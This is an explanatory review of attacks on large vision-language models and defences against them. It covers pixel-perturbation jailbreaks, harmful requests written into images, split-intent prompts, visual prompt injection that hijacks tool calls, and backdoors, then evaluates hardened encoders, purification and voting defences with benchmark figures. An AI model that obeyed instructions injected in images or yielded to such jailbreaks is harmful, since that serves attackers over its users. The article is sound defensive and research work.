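# Attacks on large vision-language models and the defences that counter them

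## How images enter a language model, and where attacks and defences act

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. It is also called a large vision-language model or a multimodal large language model. People use these models to describe photographs, read documents and charts, answer questions about medical scans and operate a computer from screenshots. Developers train them to refuse certain requests. Attackers try to make a model answer those requests, misdescribe an image or obey someone other than its user. Whether a defence helps depends largely on the stage of image processing at which the attack takes effect.

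### From pixels to an answer

Suppose a user gives Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google DeepMind, a photograph of a medicine bottle and the question "How many tablets a day?" *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the dimensions at each step. The photograph enters as 896 × 896 pixels. An image encoder, a network of about 417 million parameters that turns an image into vectors (lists of numbers), divides it into a 64 × 64 grid of patches. Each of the 4,096 patches measures 14 × 14 pixels and gets one vector. Averaging neighbouring vectors reduces the grid to 16 × 16, or 256 vectors, each covering 56 × 56 pixels. A connector, here a single linear projection, then converts these vectors to the width the language model uses.

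A tokenizer splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. The language model receives 256 image vectors and a handful of word vectors as one sequence, then writes its answer one token at a time. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) says that in the similar Qwen 2.5 VL, image vectors enter the context "like the embedding of any other token". The image can therefore influence the answer as directly as a typed word can.

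Many current models still use this structure. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder, a small two-layer network that merges each 2 × 2 block of image features into one visual token, and a language model. *ResVision* (2026) finds the same merging step in the newer Qwen3.8. The exceptions matter because they lack a part that some defences attach to.

The 12-billion-parameter model in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) has no image encoder. A single matrix multiplication feeds raw patches of 48 × 48 pixels into the language model. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) reports that the early and middle layers of the language model do the work of an encoder, and that the answer depends strongly on the image positions up to layer 22. A defence that hardens the encoder therefore has no separate component to work on in this model. In the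 model of the *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026), image vectors stay outside the text sequence, and 12 of the 48 layers read them through cross-attention. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) instead turns an image into discrete codes that extend the model's vocabulary, with 1,024 codes for an image of 512 × 512 pixels.

### Why pixels are easier to search than words

An attacker who wants a particular answer has to search for an input that produces it. This search is awkward with text because each token comes from a fixed list (262,000 entries in Gemma 4), nothing lies halfway between two entries, and swapping one token for another usually changes the sentence in a way readers would notice. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the continuous, high-dimensional space of images, which it calls a weak link.

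The 896 × 896 photograph holds 896 × 896 × 3 = 2,408,448 colour values, and an attacker can change each of them slightly. The model computes its answer from the pixels using mostly smooth arithmetic, so the attacker can use calculus to find, for all these values at once, whether raising or lowering each one makes a chosen answer more likely. Each change has a negligible effect on its own, but the effects of more than two million coordinated changes add up.

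Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the attacked image as x + δ and limit the change δ by ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. With p = ∞, no pixel value may change by more than ε, so the changes are faint but can cover the whole image. With p = 0, the limit applies to how many values change, and those few may change a lot. A design with discrete codes, like that of Apertus 1.5, breaks the smooth path from pixels to output where vectors become codes. An attacker can still adjust the pixels as freely as before, so the design probably makes the search for δ harder without ruling it out.

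### Why refusals learned on text may not cover the image

A jailbreak is any input that gets a model to answer a request its safety training should have made it refuse. Most of that training uses text. One practical reason, according to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026), is that harmful examples combining images and text are much harder to collect than harmful sentences. A vision-language model therefore tends to inherit its refusals from the language model inside it. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) attributes the resulting safety gap to what Wei and colleagues call "mismatched generalization", in which safety training does not extend to every kind of input the model can handle.

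Ye and colleagues add two causes related to how developers attach vision to a language model. Many developers freeze the encoder and train only the connector and the language model, which leaves the encoder without any safety training. Training on image tasks also weakens refusals that the language model learned earlier. Freezing cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap also appears in Qwen3-VL. Qwen Team froze that model's encoder only in the first stage of training, then trained all parts together on roughly two trillion tokens.

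Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for that in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*. They searched ten models for single units ("neurons") whose activity causes refusal, by replacing each unit's activity with its average on safe requests and checking whether the model became less likely to refuse. They found between 48 and 130 such units per model with typed harmful requests, but between none and nine with harmful pictures beside a neutral question. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they found 92 with text and 3 with images. Disabling the text units lowered the refusal rate for openly harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average, while disabling the image units changed it by about one point.

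The models' behaviour is consistent with this account. When given a neutral question alongside each image, InternVL3.5-8B refused 57.8% of natural harmful images but 89.2% of images with the harmful request written in them. Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on the text, including text that a model reads in an image. They conclude that models also react to harmful pictures, but that this reaction is spread thinly across many internal directions.

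Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, call this conclusion incorrect. They attached a plain white image to 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful requests and ran them through 22 model settings. Refusal shifted clearly in 17 settings, becoming stricter in 10 and looser in 7. The two findings conflict less than Zhang, Feng and colleagues suggest. An everyday photograph shifted refusals about as much as the white image did, so the presence of an image mattered rather than its content. Li and colleagues had also selected requests that models almost always refuse as text, which leaves little room for a shift to show.

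D'Incà and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the stricter models' behaviour. In Gemma 3, the internal signals of both safe and unsafe images lean towards the direction associated with refusal. This evidence suggests that a model's refusals respond more reliably to the presence of an image, and to words in it, than to what it depicts.

Google DeepMind reports minimal policy violations when it tested Gemma 4 on image inputs without filters around the model. However, a low violation rate on test requests is weak evidence of how the model handles inputs that an attacker has deliberately searched for.

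### What the attacker can reach, and which step gives way

Ye and colleagues classify attackers by their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the answers. A grey-box attacker knows the architecture or has one component, and prepares the attack on a substitute model.

That middle position is easier to reach than it sounds because developers reuse encoders. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares thirteen open models, nine of which use one of two encoders. Researchers also label the same attack differently. Images prepared on public encoders misled Google's closed chatbot Bard in 22% of attempts. Ye and colleagues classify that work as a grey-box attack, while Jain and colleagues present it as a black-box result.

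Attacks that exploit the same step in a model's handling of its input or training data form a family. Five families matter for images.

Pixel-perturbation attacks use computation to change an image's pixel values, often too slightly for a person to notice. They exploit the encoder, which can turn two images that look alike into quite different vectors. The attacker needs white-box access, or grey-box access to a similar encoder and an attack that happens to transfer to the target. The goal may be a jailbreak, a false description or an action. Jain and colleagues cite work by Fu and colleagues in which altered images made a model call tools that the user had not asked for.

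Text-in-image attacks need only black-box access and no computation on the model. The attacker puts the harmful request into the image, either as readable words or as a scene that conveys it, and adds a neutral text prompt. The weakness is at the point where the image content passes to the language model, which can recognise the content but may not apply the refusals it learned from typed text. The goal is typically a jailbreak.

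A split-intent attack also aims to jailbreak the model, but it spreads or disguises the request so that neither the image nor the text looks harmful alone. The harmful meaning forms only when the language model combines the two, so a filter that checks them separately beforehand misses it. Most versions work with black-box access, although an early one by Shayegani and colleagues relied on a copy of the encoder.

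In all of these jailbreaks, the attacker is usually the user. In visual prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who places instructions in an image, page or screen that a model reads while working for a user. For example, an attacker could put a sticker on the medicine bottle with instructions for the model. The attack works because the language model receives a single sequence with no firm boundary between instructions and material to work on. Written instructions require only black-box access, while hiding instructions in pixel changes requires more. The attacker wants to control the model's answer or, if the model runs as an agent with tools, its actions.

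Poisoning happens before the model is used. The attacker inserts examples into the training data or tampers with a component that others will reuse. A backdoor is behaviour planted in this way that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a small pattern in an image. The planted behaviour can serve any goal. The terms white-box, grey-box and black-box describe this attacker poorly, because the attack depends on access to the data or the component, and the attacker may know nothing about the finished model.

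The families describe channels, and each channel can serve several goals. Altered pixels alone have been used for jailbreaks, false descriptions and unwanted tool calls. An attacker can also pursue one goal through several channels, for example by seeking a forbidden answer with altered pixels, written words, a split request or a planted trigger. Jain and colleagues lay out a grid of four goals (wrong output, unsafe output, loss of control, corrupted training) against the three levels of access, and each of the twelve cells contains at least one published attack. Attackers also mix channels, as in HADES, which Ye and colleagues describe as combining written words, a generated picture and pixel changes in one image.

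### Where a defence can act

A defence can act on the training data, the encoder, the input, the model's internal activations, the answer, or the actions of an agent. Developers can remove suspicious examples from the training data, or train the model further on examples in which harmful requests are refused and harmless ones are answered, which is called safety fine-tuning. They can also train the encoder on perturbed images so that small changes to an image have little effect on its output.

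Input defences check or change what the model receives. As Ye and colleagues describe it, CIDER removes noise from an image step by step and rejects the input if the image's similarity in meaning to a harmful query changes too much. SmoothVLM adds random noise to disrupt adversarial patches. AdaShield leaves the image unchanged and puts a safety instruction before the user's text. A guard model, a separate model that labels content as safe or unsafe, can check the input, the answer or both. Activation methods such as CMRM act inside the model. They estimate how an image shifts the model's internal signals and push those signals back towards their text-only values. An agent's operator can also restrict which tools the model may call after it has read untrusted content.

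A defence's position affects which attacks it can stop. Defences near the input act on the channel an attack uses, so noise removal works the same way whether the noise was meant to cause a jailbreak or a false caption, but it does nothing against a clearly written sentence. Defences near the output act on the attacker's goal. A guard model that reads answers can catch a harmful one however the request got in, but it will not flag a false caption in harmless words or a calendar entry that the user never wanted.

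### What the surveys' classifications hide

Liu and colleagues sort attacks into adversarial attacks, jailbreaks, prompt injection and poisoning, and do not cover defences. Their scheme fails to separate technique from goal. "Adversarial" describes a technique and "jailbreak" a goal, so a perturbed image that causes a jailbreak belongs in both groups. Someone looking for a defence would need to know about the perturbation.

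Ye and colleagues divide both attacks and defences into those that act during training and those that act during use. Within the second group, they sort attacks by the attacker's access to the model and defences by where they act, so the two sets of categories do not correspond. They class both SmoothVLM and AdaShield as input defences, although SmoothVLM targets patches and AdaShield targets prompts.

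Jain and colleagues classify attacks by goal and link defences to the resulting groups, which makes their survey the most useful of these for matching defences to attacks. However, their "safety" group includes both optimised pixels and written requests, which call for different remedies. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) keeps attacks, defences and evaluation on three separate axes. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* starts from what changes when a model combines several kinds of input, which suits split-intent attacks better than dataset poisoning.

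Sorting by the step exploited gives a more direct match:

| Attack family | Step exploited | Defences designed for it | Where they act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel perturbation | Encoder's sensitivity to small changes | Encoder training on perturbed images; noise removal; added random noise | Encoder, input |
| Text-in-image | Refusals tied to typed text | Safety instructions in the prompt; safety fine-tuning with images; correction towards text-only signals | Input, training data, activations |
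| Split intent | Meaning that forms only in combination | Guard models that judge image and text together | Input, answer |
| Visual prompt injection | No boundary between instructions and data | Separation of trusted and untrusted content; injection detectors; limits on tools | Input, actions |
| Poisoning and backdoors | Trust in training data and reused components | Filtering of examples; search for triggers; pruning and retraining | Training data, finished model |

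If this hypothesis holds, a defence should lower the success of attacks in its own row and do little against attacks in the others. The exceptions should mainly be defences that inspect the model's answers. Defence transfer refers to whether a defence built for one family of attacks also works against another.

### Attack success and false refusal

One of the two measurements needed to test the hypothesis is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that a stated judge counts as achieving their aim. The judge can be a list of refusal phrases, another model or a person, and the choice affects the rate. D'Incà and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it matches a stock phrase. Li and colleagues compared phrase matching with a model's judgement after disabling the text units. In some models, the stock phrases mostly disappeared, but the model judge still classified answers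 as refusals. An attack can also fail without a refusal, because the answer may be useless. The rate holds only for the attacks tried, and an attacker who knows the defence may do better.

A false refusal is a harmless request that the model refuses, and a false alarm is a harmless input that a detector flags. Attack success rate can mislead without the rate of these errors, because a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero. Zhang and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate how well a model discriminates from how readily it refuses. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, F the share of harmless ones, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Then d′ = z(H) − z(F) measures how well refusals distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and c = −½(z(H) + z(F)) measures the threshold for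 refusing. A lower c means more refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

In their test of Qwen3-VL-2B, attaching a blank image raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 90.1% to 96.8%, which on its own would look like a safety gain. But it also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 40.0% to 74.1%. By these rates, d′ fell from about 1.5 to about 1.2, meaning the model became worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

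## Training the image encoder to resist small pixel changes

The most direct defence against pixel-perturbation attacks is to retrain the encoder until it produces similar vectors for images that look alike. Most of the evidence comes from LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model that connects CLIP's image encoder to a language model. OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with their captions.

### What a change of 4/255 looks like

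An image file stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A limit of ε = 4/255 lets an attacker raise or lower each number by at most 4, which is 1.6% of the range. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes changes of 2/255 as completely imperceptible and says that a user might notice 4/255 when looking closely.

The limit still leaves a lot of freedom. In the 896 × 896 photograph of the medicine bottle, each of 2.4 million colour values can take up to nine levels, and the attacker wants the combination that does the most damage. Let φ(x) be the encoder's output for the original image x, and let z be an altered version. The worst case for the encoder is

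max ‖φ(z) − φ(x)‖₂² over all z with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

An attacker may target the final answer instead of the vectors, but the limit on z is the same and the change still has to pass through φ. *SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026) traced such changes through LLaVA-1.5. The gap between the clean and attacked images' vectors grew from layer to layer in the encoder and persisted in the language model.

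### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training replaces ordinary training images with the most damaging versions that the limit allows. Doing this from scratch for a large model is expensive, so Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's existing encoder. Their method, FARE, works as follows:

1. Run an unaltered image x through a frozen copy of the original encoder and keep the result, φ_org(x), as the target.
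2. Search within ε of x for the image z whose vector, in the encoder being trained, lies farthest from the target.
3. Adjust the encoder's weights to bring φ(z) closer to the target.
4. Repeat with other images.

As a formula, this is

min over φ of Σᵢ max{ ‖φ(z) − φ_org(xᵢ)‖₂² : ‖z − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε }.

The inner maximisation finds the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the encoder to resist it. FARE needs no labels. Two passes over the ImageNet photo collection were enough to train the encoder, using about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training.

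Because of this choice of target, the new encoder can go straight into an existing model. The permitted values of z include the unaltered image, so a small worst-case loss also keeps φ(x) close to φ_org(x). The connector and the language model then receive nearly the same vectors as before and don't need retraining. TeCoA, an earlier method by Mao and colleagues, lacked this property. It pulled the vectors of perturbed images towards those of ImageNet's category names, which could distort the vectors of everything outside those categories. It also compared only the directions of vectors, so their lengths, which LLaVA also uses, could change.

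The search in step 2 finds only an approximate worst case, so a low training loss doesn't guarantee robustness, and the encoder must be tested against strong attacks. Schlarmann and colleagues tested encoders in LLaVA-1.5 by scoring its captions for photographs from the COCO dataset with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people. With plain CLIP, the score fell from 115.5 on clean images to 3.1 under attack at 4/255. A FARE encoder trained at 4/255 scored 102.4 on clean images and 40.9 under attack, compared with 88.3 and 35.3 for TeCoA, but the attack still cut FARE's score by more than half. Training FARE at 2/255 instead raised the clean score to 109.9 and lowered the score under attack to 31.0.

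### Other training targets and larger encoders

Sim-CLIP+, which Hossain and Imteaj (2024) present in *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks*, compares φ(z) with φ(x) from the same encoder, not with a frozen original. An encoder could satisfy this goal by giving every image the same vector. To prevent that, training holds one of the two vectors fixed while the other moves towards it, then swaps their roles. Hossain and Imteaj report hardly any drop in clean performance for an encoder trained at 4/255 on ImageNet. In a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, COCO caption scores fell from 118.9 to 115.3, and accuracy on the question set OKVQA rose from 54.3% to 55.7%. One would expect a larger drop, because the training loss ignores vector length and doesn't tie the encoder to the original CLIP. The paper gives no caption scores under attack.

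Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, retested the closely related Sim-CLIP and found that it lost about 20 points on clean COCO images. They also took encoders of 632 million and 1 billion parameters that other researchers had trained adversarially on web-scale data, and trained LLaVA's connector and language model to work with them. This takes more compute, and the encoder can no longer be swapped in without retraining the rest of the model, but the caption score under attack at 4/255 was more than double FARE's.

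Dual adversarial fine-tuning (DAFT) also swaps in a fine-tuned image encoder. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train the encoder with the loss L_sem + 0.5 × L_vis. L_vis is the squared distance used in FARE. L_sem penalises the encoder unless the perturbed image matches its own caption better than the most similar wrong caption in the batch, by a set margin. They trained on COCO images and captions with pixel changes of up to 4/255, and retrained FARE on the same images for a fair comparison.

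| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B | Tested by | COCO, clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | TextVQA, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | Malik and colleagues | 126.5 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 44.1% |
| FARE | Malik and colleagues | 117.3 | 54.5 | 35.1 | 18.0 | 33.4% |
| Sim-CLIP | Malik and colleagues | 106.8 | 50.6 | 34.6 | 15.0 | 24.9% |
| Robust-LLaVA, 1 billion parameters | Malik and colleagues | 110.4 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 47.1 | 24.3% |
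| Plain CLIP | Wang and colleagues | 121.6 | 7.9 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 45.3% |
| FARE, retrained on COCO | Wang and colleagues | 107.8 | 56.9 | 45.2 | 28.3 | 26.4% |
| DAFT | Wang and colleagues | 105.3 | 59.9 | 48.1 | 30.6 | 25.2% |

The COCO columns give CIDEr scores. All the hardened encoders were trained against pixel changes of up to 4/255. Scores are comparable only within one set of tests, because the samples and attacks differ between sets.

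DAFT beats FARE by only two to three points on attacked captions. Most of its resistance comes from FARE's distance, which it also uses. Under attack at 2/255, DAFT averaged 41.5 over two caption datasets. Removing the caption loss lowered that to 39.2, and removing FARE's distance lowered it to 30.1.

Malik and colleagues also combined a hardened encoder with plain CLIP in one model, hoping to keep the strengths of both. The captioning score on clean COCO images recovered to 125.9. But under a lighter attack than the one in the table, the pair scored only 18.1 at 4/255, compared with 93.2 for the hardened encoder alone, because an attacker can target the model through the weaker encoder.

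### One encoder against several goals

In LLaVA, an image reaches the language model only through the encoder's vectors. If an altered image produced exactly the same vectors as the original, the model would give the same answer, whatever the attacker's goal. In practice, hardened encoders only reduce the difference between the vectors, so they need to be tested against each goal separately.

This defence works best against attacks that try to force an exact text. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA produce six such texts, including a fake command to send an email, using 25 images for each. With pixel changes limited to 4/255, the attack succeeded in all 150 attempts against plain CLIP and in none against the FARE encoder trained at that limit. They conclude that such attacks are "no longer possible", but 150 attempts are too few to establish that. Malik and colleagues doubled the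 limit to 8/255 and used three texts. Their attack succeeded in 12% of attempts against FARE, 2.7% against Sim-CLIP and none against the billion-parameter encoder. Forcing an exact sentence probably takes much finer control than spoiling a caption, which would explain why an encoder can block the first but only moderately resist the second.

For jailbreaks, the rate without any attack matters. Schlarmann and colleagues paired attacked images with 40 harmful prompts:

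| Largest pixel change | Harmful answers, plain CLIP | Harmful answers, FARE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 |

FARE removed most of the increase caused by the altered pixels, but it had no effect on the dozen prompts that LLaVA answered even without a perturbation. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness, since stronger jailbreak attacks could follow. Malik and colleagues ran a similar attack at 128/255, half the colour range, with 1,200 prompts designed to draw out toxic text. Plain CLIP led to 503 toxic answers, Sim-CLIP to 422, FARE to 299 and the billion-parameter encoder to 137.

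Hossain and Imteaj report that Sim-CLIP+ lowered the success rate of another pixel-based jailbreak from 34.0% to 19.3%, while FARE lowered it to 24.0%. Their evidence is weaker because they prepared the attack images on other models rather than the one with the hardened encoder. This choice made a large difference in Schlarmann and colleagues' tests of LLaVA with FARE. Images prepared against a different model with plain CLIP left its caption score at 108.8, roughly its clean level, while images prepared against the FARE model itself cut the score to 40.9. Some of Hossain and Imteaj's toxicity figures are also inconsistent. For one undefended model, they list 43% of answers as having at least one toxic attribute but 48% as having one particular attribute.

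An attacker may also want to waste the operator's computing time. *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images* (2024) introduced image changes that make a model's answers needlessly long. A hardened encoder should help here for the same reason it helps against other attacks, but this is an inference, because Schlarmann, Hossain, Malik, Wang and their colleagues did not measure answer length. Chen and colleagues included such an attack in their comparison of defences, but they scored the quality of the captions rather than their length.

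### Where the protection stops

Training aims to guarantee resistance only to pixel changes of up to ε. In Malik and colleagues' tests, FARE's caption score at 8/255, twice its training limit, was half its score at 4/255. Chen and colleagues tested the billion-parameter encoder against larger changes. Its COCO score was 14.7 at 16/255 and 2.3 at 32/255, where undefended LLaVA scored 1.7. A sticker that completely repaints a few pixels also exceeds the limit.

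Hardened encoders still helped against the jailbreak attack at 64/255 and 128/255, but this does not show that they remain stable under large changes. The jailbreak attack used one altered image for many prompts, while the caption attack altered a separate image for each test. This difference could explain the apparent conflict with the caption results at 32/255.

Hardening also lowers performance on clean images, especially where fine detail matters. In Wang and colleagues' tests, DAFT reduced accuracy on general questions about images (VQAv2) from 76.7% to 66.7%, and on questions about words in photographs (TextVQA) from 45.3% to 25.2%. Small letters consist of small local differences in colour, so training an encoder to ignore small differences probably makes letters harder to read. Object recognition declines less. On a test of whether a named object is in the picture, Schlarmann and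 colleagues measured an F1 score (a combined measure of false positives and misses) of 84.5 with plain CLIP and 76.3 with FARE.

Training an image encoder to resist attacks does not make it resistant to bad weather. Malik and colleagues added artificial fog to COCO photographs. From the lightest fog to the heaviest, caption scores fell by 14% with plain CLIP, 57% with the billion-parameter encoder and 84% with FARE. For an outdoor camera, fog could be a worse problem than an attack.

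Hardening the encoder should do nothing against attacks that place readable text in the image. FARE trains the encoder to reproduce the original encoder's output for the clean image. If the clean image contains a harmful request in large letters, that output includes the request, and even a perfectly hardened encoder would preserve it.

Direct tests found a modest effect. Malik and colleagues tested HADES, the attack that combines written words with a generated picture, without its pixel optimisation. It succeeded in 62.4% of attempts with plain CLIP, 55.9% with FARE, 55.8% with Sim-CLIP, and 48.1% and 45.4% with the two larger encoders. Hossain and Imteaj tested the full version, which includes pixel changes, so a drop in its success rate could come from resistance to those changes alone. The attack still succeeded in 64% to 74% of attempts with Sim-CLIP+.

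Some of the drop in attack success may occur because the model cannot read the request in the image. The encoders with lower attack success also score lower on TextVQA. Poor reading cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Sim-CLIP reads about as badly as the larger encoders but blocks fewer attacks. A defence that leaves roughly half of the attacks working is weak, and the loss of reading ability is a serious drawback. *SCAM* (2025) tested photographs that contain misleading words and found that a CLIP-type encoder that resisted such words better on its own brought no improvement when used in LLaVA, although that encoder had not been adversarially trained.

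The evidence is also limited almost entirely to LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which use a frozen CLIP encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues expect FARE to work on models whose developers trained the encoder along with the rest of the model, as Qwen Team did for Qwen3-VL, but they did not test this.

### Correcting the vectors at test time

Other methods leave the encoder unchanged and correct its output for each image at test time. *T-VSS* (Jang, Seo and colleagues, 2026) makes 63 randomly cropped, flipped and edited copies of the image and runs all 64 versions through CLIP. It subtracts the original's vector from each copy's vector and keeps the few directions that account for 90% of the differences. For an attacked image in CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder, this leaves about two directions on average. Within those directions, it searches for the single correction that makes CLIP's classification most certain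 when added to all 64 vectors. Copies whose vectors are similar to their neighbours' count for more.

On eight image-classification datasets, attacks at 4/255 reduced that encoder's accuracy to 0.0%. T-VSS raised it to 53.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 69.1% to 68.1%. In these tests, CLIP worked as a classifier, picking one name from a fixed list, which T-VSS needs to measure certainty. Vision-language models that write free text have no such list, and Jang and colleagues did not test any.

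The attacker in those tests also ignored the defence. When Jang and colleagues let the attack take T-VSS into account, accuracy with the ViT-B/16 encoder fell from 50.6% to 4.0% on flowers and from 37.4% to 7.2% on textures. Their comparison of T-VSS with FARE on a smaller encoder (41.0% against 40.2%) is weak evidence of which defence is stronger, because they appear to have prepared the attack images against plain CLIP. A TeCoA encoder kept an accuracy of 32.2% in that comparison, but only 12.3% in another test where the attacks targeted the TeCoA encoder itself. Adding T-VSS raised that to 22.0%, so the two approaches can work together.

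Results on classifiers can be a misleading guide to how defences perform on full models. In a survey of defences for CLIP classifiers, *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, Fu and Zhang (2026) find that methods that need no training do better than adversarial fine-tuning against attacks limited to pixel changes of 1/255. One such method, from *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026), estimates the direction in which an attack pushed the image's vector and moves the vector back. Jang and colleagues measured its accuracy on one dataset at 98.8% for attacked images and 90.4% for clean ones. The higher accuracy on attacked images suggests that the method relies on traces left by that particular attack.

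In Chen and colleagues' comparison on LLaVA, the same method raised the COCO score at 4/255 only from 15.0 to 19.4, while the billion-parameter hardened encoder reached 76.5. Some methods that smooth or compress the image before it enters the encoder scored higher, up to 101.9, but the attack images were prepared without taking those methods into account.

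## Cleaning or testing an image before the model answers

A company that rents a model over the internet cannot retrain the encoder because it does not have access to the weights. It can still change an image before the model receives it, or run the model on several altered versions and compare the answers. A pixel-perturbation attack depends on the exact values of many pixels, so a modest change to the image may break it. Some defences use this fragility to remove the attack, and others to outvote or detect it.

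### Removing the perturbation

A simple filter blurs the image by replacing each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it. Suppose an attacker has raised or lowered every colour value by 4, choosing each direction independently. The average of nine such changes is typically about 4/√9 ≈ 1.3, so the blur removes about two thirds of the perturbation. The same blur only softens the edges of a black letter with strokes ten pixels wide. Real perturbations shrink less because neighbouring changes often have the same sign.

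Diffusion purification is a more elaborate defence that uses a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. The defender adds a little random noise to the image to drown out the attacker's fine pattern, and the diffusion model then restores a natural-looking picture. In *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) measured how well denoising works against jailbreak images. As denoising progressed, the images' vectors moved away from those of the harmful requests, but many of the denoised images still jailbroke the model.

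Instead of removing noise, the defender can add a pattern that counteracts the attack. Oh, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *UniGuard*, search for a single pattern v that makes harmful text as unlikely as possible:

min over v of Σᵢ log p(cᵢ | s, x_adv + v), with ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε.

Each cᵢ is a sentence from a collection of 574 harmful strings, s is the system prompt and x_adv is an attack image. The operator then adds v to every incoming image, harmless or not, and appends a short safety text to the user's prompt.

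On LLaVA-1.5, UniGuard lowered the attack success rate from 81.6% to 25.2%. Its learned image pattern alone lowered the rate to 38.8%, about the same as a 3 × 3 blur (39.0%) or diffusion purification (40.4%). The rest of the gain came from the added text, and an ordinary written sentence worked almost as well as an optimised string. A blur combined with that sentence might work as well as UniGuard, but Oh and colleagues' main comparison does not include that combination. They also counted an attack as successful only if software rated the answer as abusive, threatening or sexually explicit, so a polite answer to a dangerous request could pass as safe.

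TTC, a method in Fu and Zhang's survey, computes a counter-perturbation when the image arrives. It raised CLIP's accuracy on attacked pet photographs from 1.0% to 57.9% but lowered its accuracy on clean ones by about four points. Like the survey's other results, this one was measured on CLIP used as a classifier, so it is weak evidence about jailbreaks.

Like a hardened encoder, all of these methods would probably let through a harmful request written in large letters. A blur strong enough to erase the letters would also erase useful text, such as the dose on a medicine bottle's label.

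### Voting over altered copies

A patch attack completely repaints a small region, like a sticker, so a faint filter may not be enough. SmoothVLM, from Sun, Wang and colleagues' *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (2024), makes several damaged copies and takes a vote:

1. Make N copies of the image and black out a random share p of the pixels in each.
2. Run the model on every copy.
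3. Have another language model judge whether each answer achieves the attacker's aim.
4. Return one of the answers that agrees with the majority.

The method comes with a probability guarantee. Let α be the chance that the attack fails on one damaged copy. The chance that it fails on at least half of N independent copies is

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N.

To put a lower limit on α, Sun and colleagues assume that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − e once the mask covers a share q of the patch. They subtract a further μ because the mask also damages the rest of the picture. This gives

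α ≥ (1 − e − μ) × P(the mask covers at least a share q of the patch).

For a patch of 32 × 32 pixels, with q = 10% and e + μ = 0.2, a mask that blacks out 15% of the image almost certainly covers the required 10% of the patch, so α is at least 0.8. With nine copies, the vote then defeats the attack at least 98% of the time. If the mask blacks out only 10% of the image, it covers enough of the patch about half the time, and the lower limit on α falls to about 0.4. The guarantee for nine copies then falls to about 25%, because voting helps only when a single copy is more likely than not to defeat the attack.

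The guarantee assumes that patches are fragile. Sun and colleagues tested this on 300 successful attack images, where random masking cut the success rate to around 5%, but they did not prove that every patch is this fragile. The guarantee also relies on the judge in step 3, which compares answers with the attacker's target text. Researchers know that text in a test, but an operator would not, and would need a more general judge that would make its own errors.

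In tests on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, SmoothVLM lowered the attack success rate to between 0% and 5%, and the answers recovered the content of the original image in 67% to 95% of cases. The guarantee covers only patches, and Sun and colleagues say the method remains vulnerable to perturbations spread over the whole image. It would probably also miss requests written in the image. Letters usually remain legible with 15% of their pixels missing, so every copy would carry the same request and the attacker would win the vote.

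Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, derive a different kind of guarantee. They use a classifier to sort the model's answers into classes, such as harmful and harmless, and calculate a radius within which no change to the input can alter the class. The guarantee requires a known limit on the classifier's error rate. Classic smoothing runs the model 100,000 times for a single input, according to Sun and colleagues, but Seferis, Wu and colleagues find that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples are enough, with little loss. However, the guarantee covers only small changes to a given input, so if a photograph of a written request already draws a harmful answer, it would merely confirm that slightly altered copies do too.

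### Measuring the shift after denoising

Denoising can reveal even an attack that it fails to remove. As a side effect of optimisation, a jailbreak image's vector lies closer to that of the harmful request than an ordinary photograph's does. Xu and colleagues' detector, CIDER, uses this similarity. The similarity alone is a poor sign of an attack because it varies widely between requests, so CIDER measures how much it falls when a diffusion model cleans the image.

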